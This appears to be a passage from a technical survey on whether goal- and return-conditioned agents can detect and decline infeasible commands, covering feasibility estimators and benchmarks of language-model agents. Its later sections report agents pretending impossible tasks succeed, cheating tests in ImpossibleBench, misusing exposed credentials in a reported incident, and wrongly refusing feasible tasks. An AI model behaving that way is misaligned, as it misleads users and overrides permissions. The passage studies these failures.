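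In the experiments in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, success depended heavily on the models. On pick and place, replacing the transformer that predicted the dynamics with a simpler network lowered the success rate from 48% to zero. Replacing the imitation network, a diffusion model that can represent several distinct actions for the same state, also lowered it to zero. The researchers suggest that the replacements couldn't combine parts of different recordings because they lacked this ability. The success rate was also lower with small imagined datasets, and levelled off only at about 3,000 trajectories.

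Randomness would cause problems even with a perfect dynamics model, because the selection keeps lucky imagined outcomes and discards unlucky ones. The researchers list environments with random outcomes as an open problem.

### The user does not learn that the target changed

Suppose a warehouse robot has never made more than 20 deliveries in a morning, and its manager commands 30. If the system clips the target to 20, the robot makes 20 deliveries, which is probably the best use of its morning. But the manager planned for 30 and doesn't discover the shortfall until noon. A warning at eight o'clock would have left time to send a second robot.

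None of these methods would have warned the manager. CWBC makes the problem harder to notice, because its penalty trains the network to act the same way whether the command is 20, 30 or 3,000. The better this training works, the less the robot's behaviour shows about whether it can fulfil the command.

A program that clips targets to the best recorded return could easily display a message when it lowers one. The message would mean only that the target exceeded that return. It would appear for feasible targets that nobody had tried, but not for a target equal to a lucky return that the robot can't repeat.

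Agents that choose their own targets don't accept one from the user. They always aim high, so they can't follow a command to earn less. They could regain this ability by using either the user's target or their own, whichever is lower. They would then follow modest commands and replace excessive ones, but the user still wouldn't know whether a command had been followed or replaced.

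## Estimating whether a command can be met

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged that agents that follow commands need a way to judge whether a command is feasible. For example, an estimate that the warehouse robot in the previous section had only a 2% chance of making 30 deliveries would have warned its manager in time.

### Familiarity and feasibility

A program could estimate how *familiar* a command is, meaning how much of the training data resembles it in the current state. It could also make a *feasibility estimate* of how likely the agent is to fulfil the command. One estimate can be high while the other is low.

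Suppose a parcel robot is waiting at a broken lift that stops at one of ten floors at random, whichever button the robot presses. The data contain 1,000 rides from this spot. A storeroom lies at the end of an empty corridor, but the robot has never gone there.

| Command | Recorded episodes that fulfil it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Take the next lift to floor 7 | 100 | 10% |
| Drive to the storeroom | 0 | 99% |

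A familiarity check would accept the lift command and flag the storeroom command. Both results would be wrong as predictions of where the parcel will end up, but the flag is a useful warning that the network has no training examples for the storeroom and might behave strangely.

Familiarity can be estimated by counting the rides that ended on floor 7, but estimating feasibility also requires the other 900 rides, which hindsight relabelling turns into successes at reaching other floors. Ding and colleagues' method avoids this problem for returns by predicting their whole distribution.

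A feasibility estimate also has to assume a policy. A command is infeasible if no policy available to the agent can fulfil it, but most of the estimators below predict whether the agent's current policy will succeed. A low estimate can therefore mean that the command is impossible or that the agent hasn't learned how to fulfil it. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to train the robot further, though not to the manager who needs 30 deliveries by noon.

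### An evaluator for a planner's goals

Zhao and colleagues built a feasibility evaluator for planning agents, which propose their own intermediate goals and sometimes propose ones they can't reach. Let D be the number of steps that a policy takes to get from state s to goal g, with D infinite if it never arrives. The goal's *τ-feasibility* is the probability of arriving within τ steps:

P(D ≤ τ) = P(D = 1) + P(D = 2) + … + P(D = τ)

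Zhao and colleagues call a goal τ-feasible if this probability is above zero, so a goal with a 1% chance of being reached qualifies. But the evaluator outputs the probability itself, so a program can set a higher threshold. A goal can also be a set of states, such as every position within one step of a door. They prove that unreachable states in the set don't affect whether the goal is feasible, so it is infeasible only if every state in the set is infeasible.

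Training this evaluator on ordinary hindsight data would make it unreliable. In the sword-and-shield game described earlier, suppose the agent picks up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. The agent can't put the sword down, so once it has the sword, it can no longer reach a state in which it has only the shield. That state never occurs in the first episode, so training pairs drawn from the same episode never include this impossible combination.

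Zhao and colleagues therefore train on pairs from three sources:

| Where the goal comes from | Share of pairs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The same episode | 50% | Accurate distances to nearby states |
| Any recorded episode on the same map | 25% | Real states that are now out of reach or far away |
| The planner's own proposals | 25% | Mistaken proposals, including states that can't exist |

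Nobody has to label the pairs as feasible or infeasible. For a recorded step from s to s′, training moves the estimate toward

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the goal, and infinite if the episode ends in s′ without satisfying it. Otherwise it is the evaluator's own estimate for the current policy from s′ onward.

For example, a policy might move back and forth between two neighbouring cells, A and B, while the goal is behind a wall. If the estimated number of steps to the goal starts at 4 for both cells, the update raises both estimates to 5, then 6, then 7, and they keep rising because the policy never reaches the goal. If the goal is instead a cell next to B and the policy goes there, the estimate settles at 1 for B and 2 for A.

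This method avoids the wrong labels that come from treating every random goal as a failure, because its update can connect separate recordings. But if no recording crosses an open doorway, the estimates for goals beyond it can rise just as they would if the door were locked.

The evaluator predicts a probability for each possible value of D. If it assigns 60% to 4 steps, 20% to 5 steps and 20% to the last category, the estimated probability of reaching the goal is 60% within 4 steps and 80% within 5. One network can therefore be used for many deadlines. In the experiments it had 16 categories, the last of which covers everything from 16 steps to never. Its output therefore can't distinguish a goal 16 or more steps away from an impossible one, and even a 12-by-12 grid has cells more than 15 moves apart.

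### What the evaluator changed

Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to three existing planners, which use it differently:

- *Skipper* draws a graph of candidate states and plans a route through it. The evaluator cuts the links to states that the agent can't reach.
- *LEAP* searches for a short chain of intermediate goals. The evaluator assigns unreachable goals a very long distance, so chains that contain them lose out.
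- *Dyna* trains on imagined steps. The program ignores an imagined step if the evaluator gives it less than a 5% chance of being possible.

About 3% of the proposed states in the sword game were impossible, and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. At those rates, a random chain of three goals would contain at least one bad goal about 22% of the time. LEAP's search can raise that chance, because a shortcut through a bad goal looks better than any real route. On the 12-by-12 version of the game, LEAP failed so often that the researchers used an 8-by-8 version instead.

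The grids were small enough to compute the true distances and check the evaluator's estimates against them. On average across 20 training runs, adding the evaluator made Skipper's estimates for infeasible goals much more accurate. Skipper also chose those goals less often and did better on new maps. LEAP showed the same pattern, and Dyna's performance improved too.

The best mixture of training pairs depended on the game. In the sword game, Skipper did best when trained on goals from other episodes and none from the planner's proposals. In a simpler game, where the agent starts with both items and no real state becomes unreachable, it did best with the planner's proposals and no goals from other episodes. The standard mixture is therefore a compromise for users who don't know which kind of infeasible goal to expect.

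All of these results come from small grid games. Zhao and colleagues also adapted the evaluator to *DreamerV2*, an agent that learns from images, but lacked the computing power to produce results. The evaluator trained on the planner's mistakes, and a user's impossible commands may look quite different. Using it for commands would probably require adding examples of what users ask for.

### Removing implausible goals

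Agents that choose goals for exploration also need feasibility estimates, though mistakes cost them less. Bagaria and colleagues start with a huge list of simple yes-or-no conditions, called *proto-goals*, such as whether a taxi is in a certain square. A proto-goal has to pass three tests before the agent can pursue it:

1. **Observed.** The condition has been true at least once in the agent's experience.
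2. **Reachable.** From at least one sampled state, the estimated value of seeking the condition is above a threshold τ₁.
3. **Controllable.** Averaged over states, seeking the condition makes it more likely than avoiding it does, by at least τ₂.

Sunny weather, the earlier example of an uncontrollable goal, fails the third test because the difference is zero. If an agent opens a door 60% of the time when it tries to and 5% of the time when it tries not to, the difference is 0.55, so the goal passes if τ₂ is, say, 0.1.

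These estimates have to take little compute because there are so many proto-goals. The program fits a simple linear model to a small batch of recorded steps and repeats this about ten times a minute. If a condition never comes true in a batch, the program treats the goal as plausible.

Bagaria and colleagues checked the controllability test against known answers in three small environments. These contained a taxi passenger's fixed destination, a timer that advances regardless of what the agent does, and pixels that light up at random. The test classified the proto-goals correctly, although its accuracy depended on how much data it had.

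The procedure would have two weaknesses as a check on a user's commands. The first test measures familiarity, so it would reject the storeroom just because the robot had never been there. This does little harm during exploration, since the goal becomes available as soon as the agent reaches it by chance. The second weakness is that the reachability test passes any goal that can be reached from at least one sampled state. In the sword game, "have no sword" would pass because the agent starts without one, even if it is now carrying a sword it can't put down.

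### Learning from failed attempts

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses the outcomes of the agent's own attempts instead. The agent is a small language model (248 million parameters) that plays a text game called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction with a list of objects. To grow a lion, for example, the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a herbivore and feed the herbivore to the lion.

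In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible. Some instructions mentioned an object that wasn't there, and others asked the agent to grow a desk. The hardest to recognise were those missing an ingredient, such as growing a coyote when there was water and a baby cow but no plant for the cow to eat.

After each attempt, the program stores the goal and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. A second copy of the language model, with a small network on top, reads the goal and predicts the probability C of success. Training on the 5,000 most recent attempts minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions,

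− r log C − (1 − r) log(1 − C)

where r is the recorded outcome. Unlike hindsight relabelling, this keeps the original goal of a failed attempt. Because the estimator reads the goal as text, failing to grow one coyote without water can also lower its estimate for growing a lion without water.

The program then picks the goals whose estimates have recently changed the most, in either direction. The estimate for an impossible goal stays at zero, so the program soon stops picking it this way. But at least 20% of goals come from a uniform random draw, and 80% of those are impossible, so the agent still spends about 16% of its episodes on impossible goals.

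The random draws also keep the agent from neglecting feasible goals it has never achieved. Those goals have estimates near zero too, and the agent won't choose them for practice if the estimates don't change. Only about 0.1% of the goals involve growing carnivores, so random draws alone would supply roughly 100 attempts at them in 500,000 episodes. The rest of the learning has to come from practising similar goals.

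In these experiments, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups of goals to reach at least 90% success in every category. But early in training, its internal representation mixed goals the agent hadn't yet mastered with impossible ones. Even at the end, a few carnivore goals remained grouped with the impossible ones. In a variant where the policy and the estimator shared their trained weights, the agent never mastered growing carnivores, and the estimator treated these goals as impossible.

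### Multiplying reachability by novelty

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, score each possible exploration goal by

SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / n(g)

Here n(g) is how often the agent has visited the goal, and V(s, g) is the expected value of γ^D, where D is again the number of steps to the goal and γ is a discount factor below 1. The score is high for goals that are both rarely visited and within reach.

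Their Theorem 3 states that if no policy in the class being considered ever reaches the goal from s, then V(s, g) = 0, and so SUN(g | s) = 0. If the agent never arrives, every term in the expected value is zero. SUN is then zero however novel the goal is, because novelty is multiplied by V(s, g). A goal that the agent reaches by luck once in a hundred attempts has a low but nonzero value.

The theorem uses the exact value function, and the agent has only a learned one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has three candidates:

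| Goal | Steps away | Visits | Exact V | SUN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby and familiar | 5 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| Distant and rarely visited | 20 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| In a sealed room | Unreachable | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The single visit to the sealed room could come from an episode that started there. If the learned network gives that room a value of 0.15 instead of zero, the room gets the highest score. Small errors matter most for rarely visited goals, because the formula divides by the number of visits.

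Yang and colleagues measured this gap in two grid worlds where they knew which squares were reachable. With the learned value function, SUN chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as a rule based on novelty alone, and only early in training. Another method, *AdaGoal*, chose them throughout training. It gives priority to goals on which several value networks disagree, and this disagreement is closer to a measure of unfamiliarity than of feasibility.

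The network's design also affected the errors. When the state and the goal passed through the same layers, squares that looked similar got similar internal representations, so the network gave non-zero values to goals that were close on the grid but unreachable. Processing the state and the goal separately made the values much more accurate.

SUN also checks its goal during the attempt. In a deterministic environment, the exact value should never fall while the agent is on its way to the goal. If the learned value drops below its level when the agent chose the goal, SUN picks a new goal. In a grid with a room that the agent could enter by accident but not leave, switching goals this way worked much better than keeping the same goal for the whole episode.

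A high exact value V also guarantees a reasonable chance of arriving soon. Yang and colleagues prove that the probability of arriving within n steps is at least V − γ^(n+1). With a value of 0.6 and γ at 0.9, the agent has at least a 49% chance of arriving within 20 steps. A low value is harder to interpret, because 0.12 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in 20 steps or that it has a 14% chance of arriving on the next step. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator can distinguish these cases because it predicts the probability of each distance.

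### Certain in one direction only

A value of zero estimated from experience is also ambiguous, because the goal may be unreachable or the agent may never have tried to reach it. To analyse this, Yang and colleagues describe a simplified version of SUN that accepts a goal only if recorded steps form a path to it from the start. Such a path proves the goal is reachable, so the check never accepts an unreachable one.

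However, this method can reject reachable goals forever. Before the agent has moved, the only goal with a recorded path is the starting state. The program selects that goal, which the agent has already reached, and the episode ends immediately, so the agent never takes a step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a complete method would need a way to discover new states.

AdaGoal's original version for small environments instead treats every goal as reachable until experience suggests otherwise, so it never excludes a reachable goal but wastes attempts on unreachable ones. Those attempts are acceptable during exploration, but a user's command calls for stronger evidence. Even a recorded path to the goal is weak evidence, since it may have depended on luck.

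### Choosing a threshold

The program has to use a numerical feasibility estimate to decide which commands to flag. Suppose users issue 1,000 commands, of which 50 are infeasible. A detector catches 90% of the infeasible commands and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 45 infeasible commands and about 48 feasible ones, so more than half of its warnings are false, even though both error rates seem low.

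Requiring a higher estimated probability of success catches more infeasible commands but also causes more false alarms. With invented but plausible error rates, the trade-off might look like this:

| Required probability | Infeasible commands caught | Infeasible commands missed | Feasible commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 (70%) | 15 | 10 (1%) |
| Medium | 45 (90%) | 5 | 48 (5%) |
| High | 49 (98%) | 1 | 190 (20%) |

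Moving from low to medium prevents ten misses but adds 38 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least about four times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from medium to high prevents four more misses but adds 142 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 36 times as bad. That could be justified if a miss might lead to a robot falling down the stairs, but not if it might only waste five minutes.

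The share of false warnings also depends on how many commands are infeasible to begin with. The same detector, with the same 90% and 5%, would give these results:

| Infeasible commands per 1,000 | Infeasible commands flagged | Feasible commands flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 800 | 720 | 10 | 99% |

The last row has the same proportion of impossible goals as Little-Zoo. A detector that is almost always right at that proportion could be a nuisance to users who rarely request impossible goals.

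If the estimated probabilities are accurate, the threshold can be set more simply. Let b be the gain from success and c the loss from failure, both compared with not trying. An attempt with success probability p is worthwhile if p × b exceeds (1 − p) × c, that is, if p exceeds c / (b + c). The threshold is 90% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 10% if it is one ninth of the gain.

The 5% threshold that Zhao and colleagues used for Dyna would be far too low for most users. It suits Dyna better because the grid is deterministic, so a correctly imagined next step has a true probability of 1 and an impossible one has a probability of 0. Almost any threshold would separate the two if the estimates were good.

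### Trusting the estimator on unfamiliar commands

A feasibility estimator is usually a neural network trained on much the same data as the policy, so if the policy is unreliable on commands outside that data, the estimator may be too.

Unlike the policy, the estimator can be trained on impossible commands, because they have a correct feasibility estimate (zero) but no correct action. Researchers can therefore extend its training to commands that the agent never fulfils, as Zhao and colleagues did with the planner's proposals and Gaven and colleagues did with failed attempts. This helps only for the kinds of infeasible command included in training, or for similar ones.

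Gaven and colleagues tested their estimator on goals that it had not trained on. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual success rates over the course of training. It compares MAGELLAN with a method that keeps a separate record for each goal, and with one that averages over groups defined by an expert:

| Type of new goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record per goal | Expert-defined groups |
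|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The method that keeps a separate record for each goal predicts no chance of success for every new goal. Its predictions for carnivores were perfect only because its agents never learned to grow any. MAGELLAN's predictions were much better for the other goals and almost as good as those based on the expert's groups, although it wasn't told which goals belong together.

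Its largest error was on carnivores, the rarest and hardest goals, where it overestimated how well the agent's skills would carry over to new goals. Overestimating is the worse error for a safety check, because the program would approve commands that the agent then fails to fulfil. The comparison also leaves out impossible goals. Gaven and colleagues show that the estimator's internal representation groups impossible goals by the reason they are impossible, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how many new impossible goals the estimator would flag.

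In some experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that adding real states from other episodes as training goals also made the evaluator more accurate on states that can't exist, although none of the added goals were of that kind. They attribute this to the greater variety of training data. Skipper's better results on new maps indirectly suggest that the evaluator's judgments carry over to those maps. However, better estimates during training could also have led to those results by producing a better policy.

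These tests use new combinations of familiar objects, new maps of a familiar game, or goals that the agent has visited before. None of them uses a target return, so they don't cover a command for twice the highest return in the data. Ding and colleagues' method can give such a target a low probability because recorded behaviour rarely or never reaches it, but this doesn't show that a better policy couldn't reach it.

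A familiarity estimate could indicate how far to trust the feasibility estimate. If the parcel robot's program uses 1,000 recorded rides to predict a 10% chance of reaching floor 7, the user can rely on that figure. But a predicted 99% chance of reaching the storeroom is an extrapolation if the program has no data from that corridor, even though the figure happens to be right.

A stricter test would withhold an entire reason for failure from the estimator's training data. In Little-Zoo, researchers could remove every goal that is impossible because there is no water, keep those that are impossible because a plant or animal is missing, and then measure how often the estimator flags the withheld goals as impossible. If it flagged most of them, it would have learned something about what growing requires. If it predicted success instead, it would miss the kind of command users need it to catch.

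## Agents that can decline a command

The manager who asked a warehouse robot for 30 deliveries needed a warning at eight o'clock. An estimated 2% chance of success could serve as that warning, but calculating it does not by itself stop the robot or alert the manager.

### What declining takes

To turn the estimate into a refusal, the system also needs:

1. **Another response.** It must be able to output something other than the next movement.
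2. **A reason to choose it.** Training or instructions have to favour declining when the command is infeasible, and only then.
3. **A safe fallback.** The robot still has to do something after it declines, even if that is only standing still.
4. **A report.** The manager has to learn that the robot declined, and preferably why.

A standard return-conditioned policy can't decline a command, because it outputs an action at every step for every command, and none of its actions signals a refusal. Some environments include an action that does nothing, but it doesn't signal a refusal either. A walking robot that applies no torque in mid-stride falls over, and its operator can't tell whether it declined the command or broke down.

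Adding a "decline" action to the network's outputs wouldn't be enough. The recordings contain no declines, and by Bayes' rule the ideal policy never takes an action that the behaviour policy never took. If researchers recorded some declines by commanding 30 deliveries and keeping the robot at its dock, hindsight relabelling would replace the command of 30 with the return the robot earned, 0. The network would learn to decline when commanded to make 0 deliveries, and its response to 30 would remain undetermined. Training would have to keep the original command and treat "decline" as the correct answer, so someone would first have to establish that the command was infeasible.

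The robot has a reason to decline a command only if a failed attempt scores worse than a refusal. If the two score the same, it should always try, however small its chance of success.

A simpler design leaves the policy alone and puts the refusal in the program that runs it:

1. Before the first step, the program estimates the chance that the policy will fulfil the command.
2. If the estimate is too low, the program keeps the robot at its dock and sends the manager a message.
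3. Otherwise it runs the policy and repeats the estimate at every step, since a feasible command can become infeasible later.
4. If the estimate drops too far, the program hands control to a fallback policy, such as one that walks to the nearest clear spot and stops.

The fallback is the hard part, because it has to work from whatever state the robot is in by then. The message is easier, at least for returns, because it can suggest a more achievable one. Ding and colleagues' method finds the highest return that recorded behaviour reaches with a chosen probability, so the program could report that 18 deliveries are likely. If the command is to reach a locked room, the program has no similar next-best value to suggest.

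### Goals that refer to something missing

A large language model that operates a browser, a terminal or other software receives its goal in words, and from the start it can reply in words that the goal is impossible instead of attempting it. Researchers measure how often it does this.

One part of *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on goals that their environment can't satisfy. One task is to sort a list by a column called "Company eye", which doesn't exist. The researchers froze the agent's record at the point where the screen showed that the column was missing, then asked each model for its next action. The agents could report that the task was infeasible, but one based on GPT-4o selected the "Company" column, the closest match on the screen. Another agent had to order six laptops with a configuration option that didn't exist, and it went to place the order without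 it.

A judge model gave full credit for reporting the problem, partial credit for looking further (by scrolling, for example) and none for acting as if the goal were possible. In this table, the first column of figures is as published, and the other two follow from the models' average scores if partial credit is half:

| Model | Acted as if possible | Kept looking | Reported the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
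| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 35% | 24% | 41% |

The other models were three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-chat and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They acted as if the goal were possible in 41% to 61% of cases.

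Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest rate of blind action but also the second-highest rate of reporting, so neither rate can be used as a measure of the other. The judge agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time, which makes small differences meaningless. Because every goal in this part was unachievable, an agent that called every task impossible would have scored perfectly. All of these models are now old.

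### Tasks with the necessary tools removed

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested newer models on a larger set of impossible tasks, which they built automatically with a procedure called *FeasiGen*:

1. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt ordinary tasks, each with a fixed list of software tools.
2. The program finds the tools that every successful run used.
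3. It removes those tools from the list.

Removing a tool can make a task infeasible, as with a payment task that has no payment tool. Another tool may still do the job, so two people checked 283 of the 1,036 tasks created this way and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In 8 of the 15 exceptions, another tool could replace the one removed.

The instructions told each model to stop and name what was missing, and not to substitute its own knowledge or unrelated tools. These are the averages over four groups of tasks:

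| Model | Continued on infeasible tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

The two models that continued least also solved the fewest original tasks. They may be weaker at the tasks, or they may sometimes stop when they could succeed. The study has no separate rate for such stops, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

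Runs in which the model failed to stop used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as runs in which it stopped early. In 91 of 100 continuations that the researchers checked by hand, the model gave an answer without calling any of the required tools, rather than persisting with the wrong ones.

Cheng and colleagues count such answers as correct and suspect that the models had memorised them from public datasets. This is doubtful, because for every model the number of answers they count as correct equals the number of continuations. For their count to be right, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have had to solve 106 of 107 retail and airline tasks without the necessary tools, although it solved only 17% of the original set with them.

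Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone. When it only planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, the pair continued on 2.6%. The researchers suggest that a planner has to list the tools it needs before either model uses them, which reveals missing tools early.

But they ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that always stopped would have scored a perfect 0%. They calculated a combined score using the second model's success rate when working alone. That assumes the planner never stops a feasible task, which is what a test of wrongful refusal would have to check.

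### Recognising a blocker without acting on it

An agent can notice that a task is impossible and still carry on. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) separately measured whether agents notice and whether they carry on. They took tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works at a command line, and from the retail part of τ²-bench, where it serves a shop's customers. They made blocked versions of these tasks and kept the feasible originals for comparison. In one blocked task, the agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The main experiments use GPT-5.5, and a few exploratory runs use GPT-4o.

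To decline a task properly, the agent had to identify the blocker, avoid falsely claiming success, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. On 64 blocked terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 (84%) but properly declined only 26 (41%). In some of the 28 tasks where it identified the blocker but didn't properly decline, it may have failed only to give the correct reason or formally abandon the task, so it didn't necessarily press on knowingly in all 28.

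Blockers that became apparent only during the work were the hardest. None of the three versions of the agent declined any of 11 new shop tasks of this kind, even though a decline would have counted whatever reason the agent gave.

To test whether the agent would keep to its judgement, the researchers also asked it once, in neutral words, to reconsider. On shop tasks, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and gave up only 2.5% of its right ones. On terminal tasks, 87% of its earlier refusals counted as proper refusals afterwards. The second check was stricter than the first, so the agent didn't necessarily change its answer in the other 13% of cases.

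Asking GPT-5.5 to reconsider, which was meant to catch overconfidence, also made it refuse 2.3% of feasible tasks at the terminal and 3.5% in the shop. GPT-4o did the same in 12 of 86 terminal runs (14%).

### Persisting, or passing the test some other way

An agent that doesn't decline may keep trying for a long time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, broke desktop-computer tasks into subgoals, some of them infeasible, and counted how many steps agents spent on each kind:

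| Model | Infeasible subgoals | Feasible subgoals it failed | Completed subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.8 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.8 | 28.7 | 9.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 21.2 |

In the same set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up too soon on feasible subgoals and persisted too long on infeasible ones. On average, it gave up on the feasible ones twice as fast.

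More reasoning doesn't reliably help an agent recognise what is impossible. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged recorded steps, it marked 9.7% as aimed at infeasible subgoals when it used no reasoning and 5.1% when it used the most, while human annotators marked 15.3%. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, reasoning lowered the continuation rate of two Qwen models by 14.6 points each but raised the largest model's rate from 40.0% to 44.7%. The largest model's longer answers tended to suggest outside services the user could try, while its shorter ones only said that the tool was missing.

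An agent may also pass the test for an impossible task without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of coding tasks altered so that a solution can pass only by cheating. The frontier models of the time cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more. Being better at feasible tasks evidently doesn't make a model more likely to report impossible ones.

This has also happened outside benchmarks designed to test it. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI investigated the 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and identified persistence on apparently impossible tasks as one contributing pattern. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

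### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of error while trying to improve the agent. They left GPT-5.5 unchanged and used a search program to modify its *harness* (the prompts, checks and control software around the model). One search kept the versions that properly declined the most blocked tasks. A separate search also gave credit for solving feasible tasks.

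| Measure | Selected for refusals only | Selected for both |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked terminal tasks properly declined (tasks used in the search) | 93.8% | 76.6% |
| Other feasible terminal tasks solved | 55.6% | 63.7% |
| Other feasible terminal tasks wrongly refused | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| New blocked shop tasks properly declined | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| New feasible shop tasks solved | 28.1% | 59.4% |
| New feasible shop tasks wrongly refused | 0% | 0% |

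The rise from 45.3% to 93.8% was measured on the same tasks that the search used to choose the harness. The gain did not carry over to new shop tasks, where selecting for refusals left the rate of proper refusals unchanged at 25.0% and cut the share of feasible tasks solved from 59.4% to 28.1%.

That loss occurred with no wrongful refusals. Pushing an agent to decline can apparently make it worse at the tasks it accepts, which a count of refusals would miss. The terminal results also suggest this. The refusal-only version solved 8.1 points fewer feasible tasks, and its extra wrongful refusals can explain at most 3.7 of those points. The shop figures come from one run of 32 tasks of each kind, so a difference of two refusals between versions could easily be chance, but a fall from 19 solved tasks to 9 is harder to attribute to chance.

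On these measurements, language-model agents attempt infeasible tasks far more often than they refuse feasible ones. Cheng and colleagues' models continued on roughly a quarter to three quarters of infeasible tasks. Even with the harness selected only for refusals, GPT-5.5 wrongly refused an average of 4.4% of the feasible terminal tasks not used in the search, and none of the new shop tasks. But as with the false alarms in the previous section, even a low rate can produce many unnecessary refusals if most user requests are feasible.

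The harm from each error depends on whether anyone is there to respond. A user who is watching can overrule a wrongful refusal in seconds. But if the parcel robot wrongly declines the trip to the storeroom at night, nobody is there to overrule it and the parcel doesn't arrive. A false claim of success can be worse than either error, because the user then has no reason to check.

### From language models to return-conditioned policies

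A language model learns from text in which people often explain that something can't be done, and an instruction can prompt it to do the same. Return-conditioned policies learn from states, actions and rewards, and no target return means "stop if this is impossible". The refusal rates above therefore don't predict how such a policy would behave. Users also can't make it decline by rewording its instructions, or ask an RvS network to reconsider.

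The gap between recognising an infeasible command and acting on that recognition carries over to return-conditioned policies. Even if a feasibility estimator attached to such a policy were right every time, the robot would keep walking unless some program acted on the estimate.

A side experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that such a program can work. They let the harness inspect the environment and write refusals itself, and 53 of 64 blocked tasks ended in a valid refusal, none of them written by the model. They gave these refusals no credit because they were studying the model's own behaviour, but a user would still have received the warning. The task would be harder for a robot's program, which usually has to estimate feasibility from sensor readings.

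Pairing feasible and blocked tasks also works for returns. If an agent can earn at most 12 per step, a return-to-go of 80 is feasible with seven steps left, since the maximum is 84, but infeasible with six, since the maximum is 72. A tester could issue the same target in both situations and record refusals and achieved returns. Running an episode from a feasible start until the target becomes infeasible would test how the agent handles late blockers, which GPT-5.5 handled worst.

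An ideal return-conditioned policy can cheat in only some of the ways a language-model agent can. If a faulty sensor credited some recorded episodes with deliveries that never happened, a command for a very high return would make the policy select the actions that preceded those false credits. It would select them simply because high returns followed, without representing the fault as a fault. Unlike a language-model agent, which can invent a loophole, it wouldn't discover one that no recording contains.
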